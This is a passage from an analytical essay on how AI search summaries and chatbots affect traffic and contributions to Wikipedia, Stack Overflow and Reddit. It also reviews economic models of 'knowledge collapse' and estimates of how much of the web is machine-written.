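The best evidence on clicks comes from an experiment with Google's AI summaries. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. They randomly split the participants into three groups. One group of 396 used Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. The rest got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style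 search, but so many quit or found ways around it that the researchers treat that group's results as exploratory.

Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, and people whose summary the extension had hidden clicked 0.61 times. The summaries therefore cut clicks by

(0.61 − 0.38) / 0.61 ≈ 38%.

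In a later article about the revised paper, Agarwal and Sen reported the cut as 39.8%. On searches that produced no summary, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66), which suggests the groups were otherwise alike. More than 95% of participants in both groups either noticed no change to their search page or were unsure whether it had changed.

The 39.8% applies only to searches that showed a summary. Across all searches, people clicked about 0.53 times per search, compared with about 0.62 if there had been no summaries, a drop of roughly 15%. People did not make up for this by searching more.

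Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. There, clicks rose from 0.32 to 0.60 when the extension hid the summary. Hiding summaries lower on the page made no difference. Google maintains that the remaining clicks are worth more to websites, but Agarwal and Sen found that visitors stayed no longer. Links inside the summaries drew only about 8% of all clicks.

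An earlier kind of evidence points the same way. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of Google users without changing what they saw. People clicked on a search result on 8% of pages with an AI summary and 15% of pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary on 1% of pages. The experiment suggests that this difference owes little to any tendency of Google to show summaries for simple questions, which would lead to few clicks anyway. With the summaries hidden, searches that would have produced one led to nearly as many clicks as other searches (0.61 against 0.66).

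The experiment covers desktop users in one country for two weeks and averages over all kinds of websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the uneven launch of the summaries to study their effect on Wikipedia alone. Google turned them on for everyone in the United States in May 2024 but did not start introducing them in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition are in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

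The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and compared monthly visits from search engines before and after the launch. The average English article received 4,222 visits a month from December 2023 to April 2024 and 3,559 from May to December. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624.5 to 556.8, although German readers had no summaries by default. Time of year could explain a fall in both. Dividing one change by the other leaves the part that affected only English:

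(3,559 / 4,222) ÷ (556.8 / 624.5) ≈ 0.945.

This is a loss of about 5.5%, and a difference-in-differences comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. If American readers made 40% of the visits and accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. This is close to the 15% that the experiment implies for websites in general, though Google has shown summaries on more searches since 2024.

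Agarwal and Sen point out that such a comparison can't rule out another 2024 event that affected English and German readers differently. Google also disputes the use of referral counts, on which the estimate is based, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported about 8% fewer human page views on Wikipedia than in the same months of 2024 and attributed the fall to generative AI and search summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*. This is the most widely quoted figure, but it only compares two years, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

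The 8% figure also depends on how well the foundation tells people from programs. Crawlers and other programs viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, and some pass for people. If the foundation's filter misses a steady share of them, growing bot traffic hides part of the human decline. If the filter has become better at catching them, the decline looks larger than it was. Pew Research Center added a second test to its own ranking of popular pages, dropping any page with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from phones, because real readers use a mix of devices.

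Henner counts 194 billion page views across Wikimedia's sites in 2016 and 177 billion in 2025, after removing known bots. If views fell by 8% over the whole of 2025, the 2024 total was about 192 billion, and nearly all of the decline since 2016 happened in one year. The comparison is rough because the two sources may filter bots differently, but it fits a recent cause better than a slow drift away from encyclopedias.

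### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reported these yearly question counts from Stack Overflow's public query tool. The last column gives the average yearly change since the row above.

| Year | New questions | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −7% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
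| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

In the first seven months of 2026 people asked 12,322 questions, and in July they asked 1,442. The busiest month, March 2014, had 207,204.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of the decline up to 2022 happened before then. One likely reason for it is how the site treated newcomers. Researchers examined 968 posts by new users and found that 49% ran into obstacles, such as moderators closing the question, nobody replying, or unexplained negative votes. The site had also built up a large archive, now about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and a programmer who finds an old answer there doesn't need to ask.

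These causes can't explain the steeper fall that followed. If questions had kept falling by 15% a year, the fastest pre-ChatGPT rate in the table, people would have asked roughly 820,000 in 2025, but they asked only about an eighth of that.

The query tool counts only questions that still exist. PPC Land argues that older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the 2014 peak was higher than the tool now counts and the fall since then was steeper than 99.3%. But many questions are deleted soon after they are posted. In a 2022 experiment by Wachs and colleagues, about 21% of the sampled questions were deleted before the follow-up. Counts for the newest months will therefore drop. July's total was 34% higher than June's, but it was counted in the first days of August, when users and moderators had had little time to delete July's questions. Some of the apparent recovery may disappear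 as they delete more.

The decline in the yearly totals sped up after ChatGPT came out, but other things changed in those months too. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with four question-and-answer sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites, one in Russian and one in Chinese, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics sites, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT at the time was bad at mathematics.

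Their statistical model gives each site its own starting level and its own trend, and removes the ups and downs that all the sites share from week to week. It attributes whatever change is left on Stack Overflow after the release to ChatGPT. The result was −0.17 on a roughly logarithmic scale, and

1 − e^(−0.17) ≈ 15.6%.

This is the average loss of posts (questions and answers together) over about the first six months. By the end of April 2023, the estimated loss had grown to around 25%. The raw number of posts fell by a third over the same period, from about 60,000 a week to 40,000, so by the model's estimate ChatGPT accounts for most of that fall. The estimate for questions alone was 12% and statistically weaker.

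The 15.6% estimate is probably too low, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions, and the comparison sites may have lost posts to ChatGPT as well. The data end in June 2023, so the estimate also leaves out the far larger losses since then. Repeating the comparison today would be hard, because AI systems have become much better at mathematics and the mathematics sites are no longer an unaffected group.

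The questions lost to ChatGPT were probably not just the poor ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in the votes that posts received in their first five weeks. If only weak posts had disappeared, the average score of the rest should have risen.

### Who still asks and who still answers

Later research found a change in the kind of question people ask. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, took 30 questions about the programming language Python from each day between late 2020 and late 2025, and had an AI model sort them by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code people included in their questions also became more complex.

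The total number of questions has collapsed, so these shares don't mean that hard questions are thriving. The table below gives rough estimates of the numbers by applying Han's shares to all questions on the site in an average month of 2022 and in December 2025, when people asked 3,314.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Questions a month, 2022 | Share in late 2025 | Questions, December 2025 | Fall |
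|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 37,300 | 6.7% | 220 | 99% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 59,400 | 35.1% | 1,160 | 98% |
| Advanced | 15% | 16,700 | 53.8% | 1,780 | 89% |

The share of advanced questions more than tripled, while their number fell by about 90%. The published shares don't add up to exactly 100%, and other languages may differ from Python, so only the broad pattern matters.

Han and colleagues found that the shift away from easy questions was concentrated in subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily, which a language model is likely to know best. They saw no similar shift between 2019 and 2022. This supports the idea that people stopped asking in public what a chatbot could tell them. It also makes the loss less serious than it looks from the totals, because a basic question about a well-covered subject probably already has an answer in the archive.

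The people who answer questions have changed too. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) grouped users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release. They counted anyone with at least ten posts, 80% or more of them questions, as a habitual asker, and anyone with 80% or more answers as a habitual answerer. In the following year, the askers posted fewer questions and more answers, while the answerers posted fewer answers.

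The habitual askers' new answers came to resemble ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. The people who posted the questions accepted a smaller share of the askers' answers than before, and a larger share of those from habitual answerers. So some of the extra answers were probably chatbot replies that people passed on, although the site had banned them.

Some of this shift might have happened without ChatGPT. Many people selected because they mostly asked questions in one year will ask relatively fewer the next, just as students with the best marks on one test tend to do a little worse on the next. Kim's team classified users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT's release, so this drift would begin at the same time as any effect of the chatbot. The data also stop in November 2023, before most of the collapse, and about 95% of users had posted too little for the team to classify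 them.

### Reddit has held up better

People have not simply stopped writing online. Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2024) found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities after ChatGPT came out, and Wachs and colleagues connect this to the stronger social ties there. Many people go to Reddit partly for company, which a chatbot provides less well than it provides correct code.

Google's summaries may even have helped Reddit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2026 study by Zhang and others in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to the summaries. The two economists suggest that Reddit benefits because the summaries cite it so often, following a data deal with Google. Wikipedia is also among the most cited sources, but it lost visits. One difference is that Wikipedia already ranked high in ordinary search results, so it had more visits to lose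 when a summary pushed those results down.

More comments don't necessarily add to the record of what people know. Research cited by Kim and colleagues found that newcomers posted more in Reddit communities about factual subjects, where a chatbot can help write the post, while experts became less active in some communities with many loyal members. If Reddit shut down or deleted a discussion, there might be no outside copy, because Reddit now blocks the Wayback Machine.

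### Do lost readers mean lost editors?

The hardest step to test is whether fewer visits lead to fewer contributors. Henner reports that new registrations on Wikipedia fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, a drop of 36%. Page views fell by only 9%, so new accounts per million page views dropped from about 20 to about 14. Most of the decline in registrations therefore came from visitors signing up less often.

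Henner doubts that AI is the main cause and calls it "an accelerant, not the fire". Registrations had been shrinking since 2016, apart from a jump in the pandemic. He thinks younger people prefer scrolling through fragments to reading articles. Phones may matter too, because their share of Wikimedia's traffic rose from 62% to 74% over the period while, in his account, Wikipedia kept designing for desktop editors.

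According to Henner, the number of edits rose by 37% over the same nine years, even though fewer newcomers joined. He worries that experienced editors who leave are becoming harder to replace. Pew Research Center counted more than 600,000 accounts in December 2025 that had made at least one edit in the previous 30 days, 45% of them on English Wikipedia. This single count can't show a trend, and it includes accounts that made only one edit. Edit totals are an even poorer measure of human effort because approved bots made nearly 40% of all edits in 2024.

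Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for an effect of AI on particular articles. They took the 2,206 articles created since January 2020 that had been among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT in 2023, to write an encyclopedia article with each title, and scored how close its text was in meaning to Wikipedia's. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate well should have lost the most.

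After November 2022, the closely imitated articles did worse in views than the others, and the difference was statistically significant. They also did worse in edits, but that difference was too small to tell reliably from chance, especially for articles older than ten months.

In the team's graphs, views and edits changed little for the closely imitated articles and rose for the others after ChatGPT came out. The conclusion that ChatGPT held the first group back assumes that both groups would otherwise have moved together. One reason to doubt this is that GPT-3.5 had learned from text up to September 2021, so it would imitate articles about later events badly, and those articles may have drawn more readers because the events were news. Two of the team, Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar, have also worked on an economic model in which people's effort to learn falls as AI improves.

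Lyu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl that found no significant drop in activity across Wikipedia as a whole after ChatGPT's launch. The two results are compatible, since a loss confined to some articles might not be visible in the total. But the sample of popular, recent articles can't show what is happening to an article like Tarn Hollow's, which has few readers and may depend on one volunteer.

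Editors may also react more slowly than readers. Many readers want a quick fact, and a chatbot is good at that. Editors often contribute because they enjoy it or feel they owe something to other contributors, and neither reason disappears when traffic drops by a few percent.

An experiment on Stack Overflow provides better evidence that small signals from visitors keep people contributing. In the summer and autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Wachs and colleagues gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and tracked the people who had asked them. The final sample had 22,856 users.

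Within four weeks, 28.8% of those with an extra vote asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest. The share who answered someone else's question rose from 16.3% to 18.4%. A second vote had no further effect. The effect on asking faded within twelve weeks, but the effect on answering lasted. The researchers think much of this effect was indirect, because the vote made the question more visible, somebody answered it, and the person who got help then helped others.

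Upvotes and answers come from visitors, so when a site has fewer visitors, fewer newcomers get this encouragement. The effect is small, about two people in a hundred, and can't account for a collapse on its own. But it suggests that a decline can lead to further decline, because a newcomer whose question gets no reply is less likely to stay and answer other people's questions.

AI can also drive contributors away without reducing the number of visits. After a company put photographs from the image site Unsplash into an AI training dataset, the photographers reacted by uploading less and leaving the site at a higher rate, according to a study that Wachs and colleagues cite. Volunteers who write for Wikipedia or Stack Overflow may mind AI training less, because they have already agreed to let others reuse what they write.

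### Answers that only one person sees

When a programmer asks on Stack Overflow why a new version of some software crashes, one person may suggest a fix and another may comment that it fails on Windows. Everyone who searches for the error later can read both. If a thousand programmers ask a chatbot instead, they may all get the fix that fails on Windows, and each has to discover this alone. Kim and colleagues note that no community examines these private exchanges and no searchable archive keeps them. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to learn from them, though. In 2023, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worried that this would give the leading company a growing advantage, since its rivals would have less public text to learn from.

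Nobody outside the AI companies can count how many private chats would otherwise have been public questions. Most probably would not have been, because posting in public takes time and risks a rude reply, so the number of chats is a poor measure of the loss. Stack Overflow's totals are a better one. If the earlier trend had continued, people would have asked 820,000 questions there in 2025. They asked about 700,000 fewer.

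Many of the questions people no longer post on the site would have repeated old ones, and the existing answers remain online. A reader who doubts a chatbot's advice about software from 2019 can still check those answers. For software released in 2026, there may be none to check, because the people who ran into its faults mostly described them to a chatbot.

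## An economic model in which shared knowledge can collapse

Programmers who ask a chatbot their questions get answers, but they add nothing that other people can read. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model of where this could lead over many years. In the model, AI can give every person better advice and still leave everyone worse off, because people stop adding to the knowledge they share. The economists call it knowledge collapse if that shared knowledge shrinks to nothing. An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, instead used the phrase to mean a narrowing of what people know towards the typical views that language models tend to produce.

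### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

The model has general knowledge, which a community shares, and personal knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. In Tarn Hollow, how much lead the town's pipes currently release is general knowledge, while whether a particular house has its own lead pipe is personal knowledge. A homeowner deciding whether to buy a filter needs both.

If a resident sends a sample of her tap water to a laboratory, she learns about her own house. If she also posts the result, she adds a little to what the town knows about its pipes. She gets almost no benefit from posting it, because one sample barely changes the town's estimate. So she tests only as much as her own house justifies and ignores the value to her neighbours.

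In the simplest version of the model, each person estimates one general and one personal number, and a decision succeeds if both estimates are within one unit of the truth. The measure of knowledge is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the remaining error. A precision of 1 gives an estimate a 68% chance of being within one unit, 2 gives 84%, 4 gives 95% and 5 gives 97%.

The AI in the model advises people only on the personal number. Suppose the homeowner starts with a precision of 1 and a test would add another 1. The test would raise her chance of getting the personal number right by 16 percentage points, from 68% to 84%. If AI advice has already raised her precision to 4, the same test adds only 2 points. It costs as much as before, so she does less testing. This is sensible for her, since she now knows more about her own house than she would have without the AI, but the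 town gets fewer test results.

### How shared knowledge ages

One equation describes the stock of general knowledge. X is its precision at the start of a period, c is what people contribute during the period, and S is how much uncertainty the changing world adds. The stock at the start of the next period is

X′ = 1 / (S + 1 / (X + c)).

The contributions first raise the precision to X + c, which leaves an uncertainty of 1 / (X + c). Then the world changes, which adds S to the uncertainty. For example, Tarn Hollow might switch to a treatment chemical that makes its water more corrosive, so that old measurements are a less reliable guide to the lead in it now. Dividing 1 by the total uncertainty gives the new precision.

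With S = 0.1 and contributions of 5 per period, a stock of 5 stays where it is:

1 / (0.1 + 1 / (5 + 5)) = 1 / 0.2 = 5.

With contributions of 0.5, the stock settles at 2, because 1 / (0.1 + 1 / 2.5) = 2. The table shows three communities over time, all starting with a stock of 5.

| Periods passed | Contributions of 5 | Contributions of 0.5 | No contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
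| 1 | 5 | 3.55 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.88 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.02 | 0.83 |
| Chance of getting the general number right after 10 periods | 97% | 84% | 64% |

A community that loses nine-tenths of its contributions still keeps about two-fifths of its stock, so the first few contributions matter most.

In the third community, the stock of general knowledge falls from 5 to 0.83 because the world changes, even though each generation in the model inherits everything that earlier ones shared, as if from a perfect archive. The model has no term for lost records. If a tenth of the stock also disappeared each period, it would fall to 0.44 instead. An archive therefore slows the loss of general knowledge but can't replace new contributions.

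This applies to knowledge of the present. Tarn Hollow's page from March 2021 becomes weaker evidence each year of what comes out of the taps now, but it remains equally good evidence of what the town found in March 2021. Its age doesn't make it less useful to someone checking a chatbot's claim about that test or suing the town over it. The model doesn't cover this use of records, so it can't show that old records are worth less overall.

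### When knowledge and effort fall together

In the model, how much people add to the stock of general knowledge depends on how large it already is. The homeowner's decision succeeds only if she is right about both the town's water and her own house, so knowing more about her house helps her less if she is probably wrong about the town's water. The 16 points she gained from a test raise her chance of a good decision by about 15.6 points when the general stock is 5, but by only about 10 when it is 0.83. With a smaller stock she tests less, so the town learns less and the next person has even less reason to test.

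Whether this spiral reaches zero depends on how much people reduce their effort to learn when the reward for learning falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. In the model, zero knowledge becomes a trap if the elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth of its previous level.

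The number 4 comes from what happens when the stock is close to zero. Holding a small stock steady takes contributions of about S × X², so if the stock falls to a tenth of its size, the contributions needed to maintain it fall to a hundredth. The reward for effort falls only to about a third, because the chance of getting the general number right shrinks with the square root of the stock. At an elasticity of 4, effort then falls to a hundredth, exactly the level required. At an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a tenth and the stock recovers, while at 6 it falls to a thousandth and the stock keeps shrinking.

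The threshold of 4 depends on how the model relates contributions to effort. In the basic version, contributions are proportional to effort. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues make them proportional to effort raised to a power, and the threshold becomes 4 divided by that power.

Above the threshold, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. With modestly accurate AI, the community's stock of shared knowledge has a high resting point and another at zero, and it settles at one or the other depending on which side of a tipping point it starts from. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, so a community needs a larger stock to avoid falling to zero. Beyond a certain accuracy, the high resting point disappears, and the stock falls to zero wherever it starts. The change is abrupt because the high resting point is still above zero when it disappears.

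Below the threshold, any community that starts with some knowledge keeps some, but more accurate AI still lowers the stock of knowledge. People's welfare first rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls, under a technical condition on how much people initially know about their own situation.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that social media posts turned the model's result into a claim that AI is mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge. The result holds only if people react strongly enough and the advice is accurate enough, and nobody has shown that either condition is met anywhere.

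### Better sharing or less accurate AI

In the model, sharing human knowledge more widely always makes people better off. Each community pools its members' contributions, so a larger community builds a larger stock of knowledge from the same effort per person. The larger stock makes learning more worthwhile, so people also try harder, and the tipping point falls. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of good pooling.

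Sharing is a limited defence against very accurate AI. In large communities, each doubling in size adds only about the same fixed amount to the accuracy they can withstand. The gain also applies to pooling what people have found out, so it is less certain if the same AI does the pooling and gives the personal advice. In another extension covering this case, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the stock of shared knowledge still shrinks towards zero as the AI's accuracy grows without limit, unless its pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

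Their more controversial proposal is to limit how accurate AI advice may be. A regulator would first ban personal AI advice, so that people had to learn for themselves and the stock could recover. Once the stock was safely above the tipping point, the regulator would allow AI advice again but add random error to keep its accuracy at the best long-run level. A community that still had a large stock could skip the ban.

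Kallel and El Louadi call this infeasible, because no company wants to make its product worse and governments would struggle to agree on a limit, let alone check compliance. They consider rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, more realistic. The economist Thiemo Fetzer accepts the mechanism and thinks markets make it worse, because they pay for personal predictions and not for checking shared knowledge. Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* proposes that universities, public agencies and similar bodies look after knowledge that anyone can audit.

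The paper's results also suggest that a limit on accuracy would be hard to set safely. In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, so a regulator who overshot the best level by a quarter would be past the collapse point. Nobody has the good measurements needed to avoid this, which would have to cover the elasticity, the speed at which knowledge ages and the size of the community. Better sharing helps whatever the values of these three quantities.

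### People who would contribute anyway

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only for personal gain. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* (an LLM is a large language model), argues that this leaves out the people who maintain knowledge for others. Anthropologists have proposed that humans evolved to live long past childbearing because older women helped to raise their grandchildren. Robbins sees a similar role for experienced doctors, teachers and engineers, who maintain knowledge for the people who depend on it. AI advice doesn't remove their reason to contribute, because they weren't contributing to get advice for themselves.

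In the equation, such people add a constant amount to c, so zero is no longer a resting point. The worked numbers support Robbins. If dedicated experts kept supplying a tenth of the original contributions and the rest disappeared, the stock would settle at 2 and the community would still get the general number right 84% of the time.

One reply is that 2 is much less than 5. Acemoglu and colleagues also considered a constant inflow of knowledge, though from AI rather than from older experts. They found that with this inflow the stock can no longer settle at zero, but that more accurate AI still lowers the level at which it settles. Another reply is that experts start as beginners, so if AI does the routine work on which young engineers used to learn, there may be fewer experienced engineers in thirty years.

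*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) models websites that depend on visitors for income. When AI answers divert those visits, the sites may no longer earn enough to replace information that is expensive to produce, even if the answers are accurate and their users are rational. A retired engineer who answers questions for pleasure would continue, but a newspaper reporter who needs the income might not.

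The number of people like Robbins's grandmothers probably varies from place to place. Wikipedia's experienced editors have kept editing while fewer newcomers have joined, which fits Robbins's argument. On Stack Overflow, even the people who mostly answered questions posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release, though some would have slowed down anyway.

### Advice that nobody understands

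The zero resting point also depends on the assumption that personal knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease and so can't treat it. The assumption is less convincing for someone who only has to follow instructions. The Tarn Hollow homeowner can fit a filter on a chatbot's advice without knowing how lead gets into water.

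If personal knowledge had some value of its own, people would keep learning a little even with no general knowledge. Their effort would add to the stock of general knowledge, which would settle above zero. The model's most extreme result, that almost perfect advice would end up worthless, would also no longer hold.

The homeowner's filter still depends on general knowledge, because somebody had to work out which filters remove lead. But in the model's equations, the AI's accuracy doesn't depend on how much people know. Kallel and El Louadi use a simplified version in which a smaller stock of general knowledge also makes the AI's advice less reliable, and they treat worsening advice as the theory's most distinctive prediction. If AI advice stayed good while public knowledge shrank, that would count against their version but not against the original model.

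Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model allows for only two fixed kinds of knowledge. People who work with AI may develop new skills, such as judging whether a machine's answer makes sense, and the model doesn't account for them. The two admit it is an open question whether these skills would make up for what people lose.

### AI that adds knowledge of its own

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the weakest assumption and point to AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions any biologist can use. Mathematics now provides an even clearer counterexample. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (2026), a lecture at Emory University, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham said that AI has been proving long-standing conjectures, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. He also quoted the mathematician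 Steven Strogatz, who uses AI to teach himself about the problem and says that many in his profession are asking what the point of their work is. So AI can add to shared knowledge and make learning easier while giving people less reason to do research themselves.

Acemoglu and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In an extension of their model, AI produces general knowledge from "synthetic data" that it generates itself. They expect this to work best where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. In this version, the stock of general knowledge can't stay at zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it.

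That last result depends on holding the AI's own contribution fixed while its personal advice improves. In practice, the same progress may improve both. When Kallel and El Louadi let the contribution grow with accuracy, the stock can rise. In the worked example, if people's contributions fell from 5 to 0.5, AI would have to add 4.5 per period to hold the stock at 5. Kallel and El Louadi also suggest that AI could help each person contribute more for the same effort, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. As Wikipedia's experience shows, somebody then has to check the extra text.

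The model fits mathematics worst. A proof that is correct today will still be correct in a century, so S is close to zero, and with S = 0 the equation becomes X′ = X + c and knowledge never goes out of date. AI can also produce new proofs entirely on a computer, and other software can check them. Knowledge of Tarn Hollow's water does go out of date, because the pipes corrode and the treatment changes, and no amount of computing can replace a sample from the tap. The collapse in the model is more plausible for this sort of knowledge, though machines could take some of the samples too.

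### One AI for everyone, or several local ones

Two of the three economists worked on a companion model in which AI learns from people's opinions and people learn from AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the DeGroot model, in which everyone begins with an independent estimate of some number and then repeatedly averages the estimates of the people they listen to. Under fairly general conditions, everyone ends up agreeing. The best outcome is the plain average of all the starting estimates, and the group's error is the distance between that average and the estimate it agrees on.

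People who listen mostly to their own group distort this average. If a majority is twice the size of a minority, its starting estimates should get 67% of the weight. As the groups separate, the majority's share approaches 80%, because the minority hears more from the majority than the majority hears from it.

The model then adds an AI that trains on a weighted average of everyone's current opinions and reports the result back, so its next training round includes opinions it has already influenced. In this example, if both groups rely on the AI equally and it gives the majority more than 80% of the weight, the outcome is worse than with no AI. Giving the minority extra weight can help if the groups are moderately separate and don't rely on the AI much, but it hurts if they are nearly mixed or very separate.

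Whoever trains such an AI won't know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. The main theorem therefore concerns training weights that improve learning over a wide range of both. If the AI updates slowly enough, a range of weights does this. If it updates too fast, essentially none do, because the AI keeps picking up current distortions and feeding them back.

The alternative is several local aggregators, which could be newspapers, professional bodies or specialised AI systems. This version of the model has two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. Each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group also relies on it more than the other group does. People learn more about both topics with local aggregators than with none. If one global AI replaces them, people learn less about at least one topic. Good results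 on each topic require giving more weight to the group that knows it, but the global AI uses the same weights for both topics.

The model assumes that each local aggregator has the right sources from the start, which gives it an advantage. A real chatbot can also choose sources by subject, using Tarn Hollow's page for its water and a medical journal for the effects of lead. To the extent that it does, the theorem doesn't apply to it. The result is most relevant where an AI gives the same popular sources priority on every subject.

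Wider pooling always helps in the first model because a larger community combines more independent measurements. It can do harm in the second because a global AI combines opinions that people have already copied from one another and from the AI itself, and more copies of an opinion add no evidence.

### The missing measurements

Neither model is fitted to data. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call their analysis "purely theoretical", and the companion paper leaves experiments to future work. A third model, in *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), is calibrated to evidence about AI trained on machine-written text, but it deals mainly with jobs. It predicts that AI will displace workers and that some jobs will return as the quality of AI's data declines.

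The knowledge-collapse paper cites falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as a sign that AI is already reducing shared knowledge. These declines support at most one step in the model, that AI reduces public contributions. They don't show that general knowledge has shrunk or that its decline has reduced people's effort. Kallel and El Louadi add that some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and internal wikis. That would be a loss for anyone who wants to check an answer, even if no knowledge had disappeared.

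They consider the elasticity of effort the most important thing to measure. They expect it to be low among doctors and lawyers, who must train and can lose their licences, and higher where nobody checks the work. They suggest studying firms or teams that get AI assistants at different times and comparing how much each contributes to public sources before and after. They would also count people who contribute less separately from those who stop altogether.

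Such a study wouldn't show directly whether the elasticity is above 4. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to more accurate AI, while the threshold concerns the response to a lower reward for learning. To connect the two, researchers would need to know how much a given improvement in AI reduces that reward. A study over a year or two would also miss slower changes, such as young people deciding not to train in a field.

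Kallel and El Louadi also urge caution because people have raised similar alarms before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics worried about printing and the internet. Writing reduced the need to memorise, but it let people keep far more than anyone could remember. Kallel and El Louadi accept that the comparison has limits, because earlier tools stored or spread people's reasoning, while AI can do some of the reasoning for them.

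## How machine-written text enters the record and feeds later models

In the companion model, an AI learns from opinions that it has already influenced. Similarly, language models learn largely from web pages, and other models have written a growing share of those pages. A later model can therefore learn a claim that an earlier one invented, sometimes with a source attached.

### How much of the web is machine-written

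*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives the largest estimate, based on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2019 and August 2026. In the latest collection, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. The study left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

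The researchers measured their main detector's false alarms on pages from before 2022, when language models wrote almost nothing on the web. The detector, a free version of Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. In tests on machine-written text, it caught about 73% of the English examples but only 36% of those in other languages. With rates like these, a researcher can correct the raw share of flagged pages:

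true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The study used a more elaborate version of this correction, with a second detector for English and separate error rates for different kinds of page.

A smaller study gives a much lower figure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran the same free detector on 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl had collected in July 2026, and flagged 10%. The larger study puts the share of English-only pages at 33%. Pew's false-alarm rate was about 1%, so if the detector caught 73% of the machine-written pages, the true share would be

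(10 − 1) / (73 − 1) = 12.5%.

Most of the gap must therefore have other causes. Pew set the detector's cut-off to agree with Pangram's commercial version. That setting was probably stricter, so the detector may have caught far fewer than 73%. Pew also ran the detector on the whole text of each page, while the larger study first removed menus and other standard text. Models have probably written or edited at least a tenth of English pages, but the evidence that they have written or edited a third is weaker.

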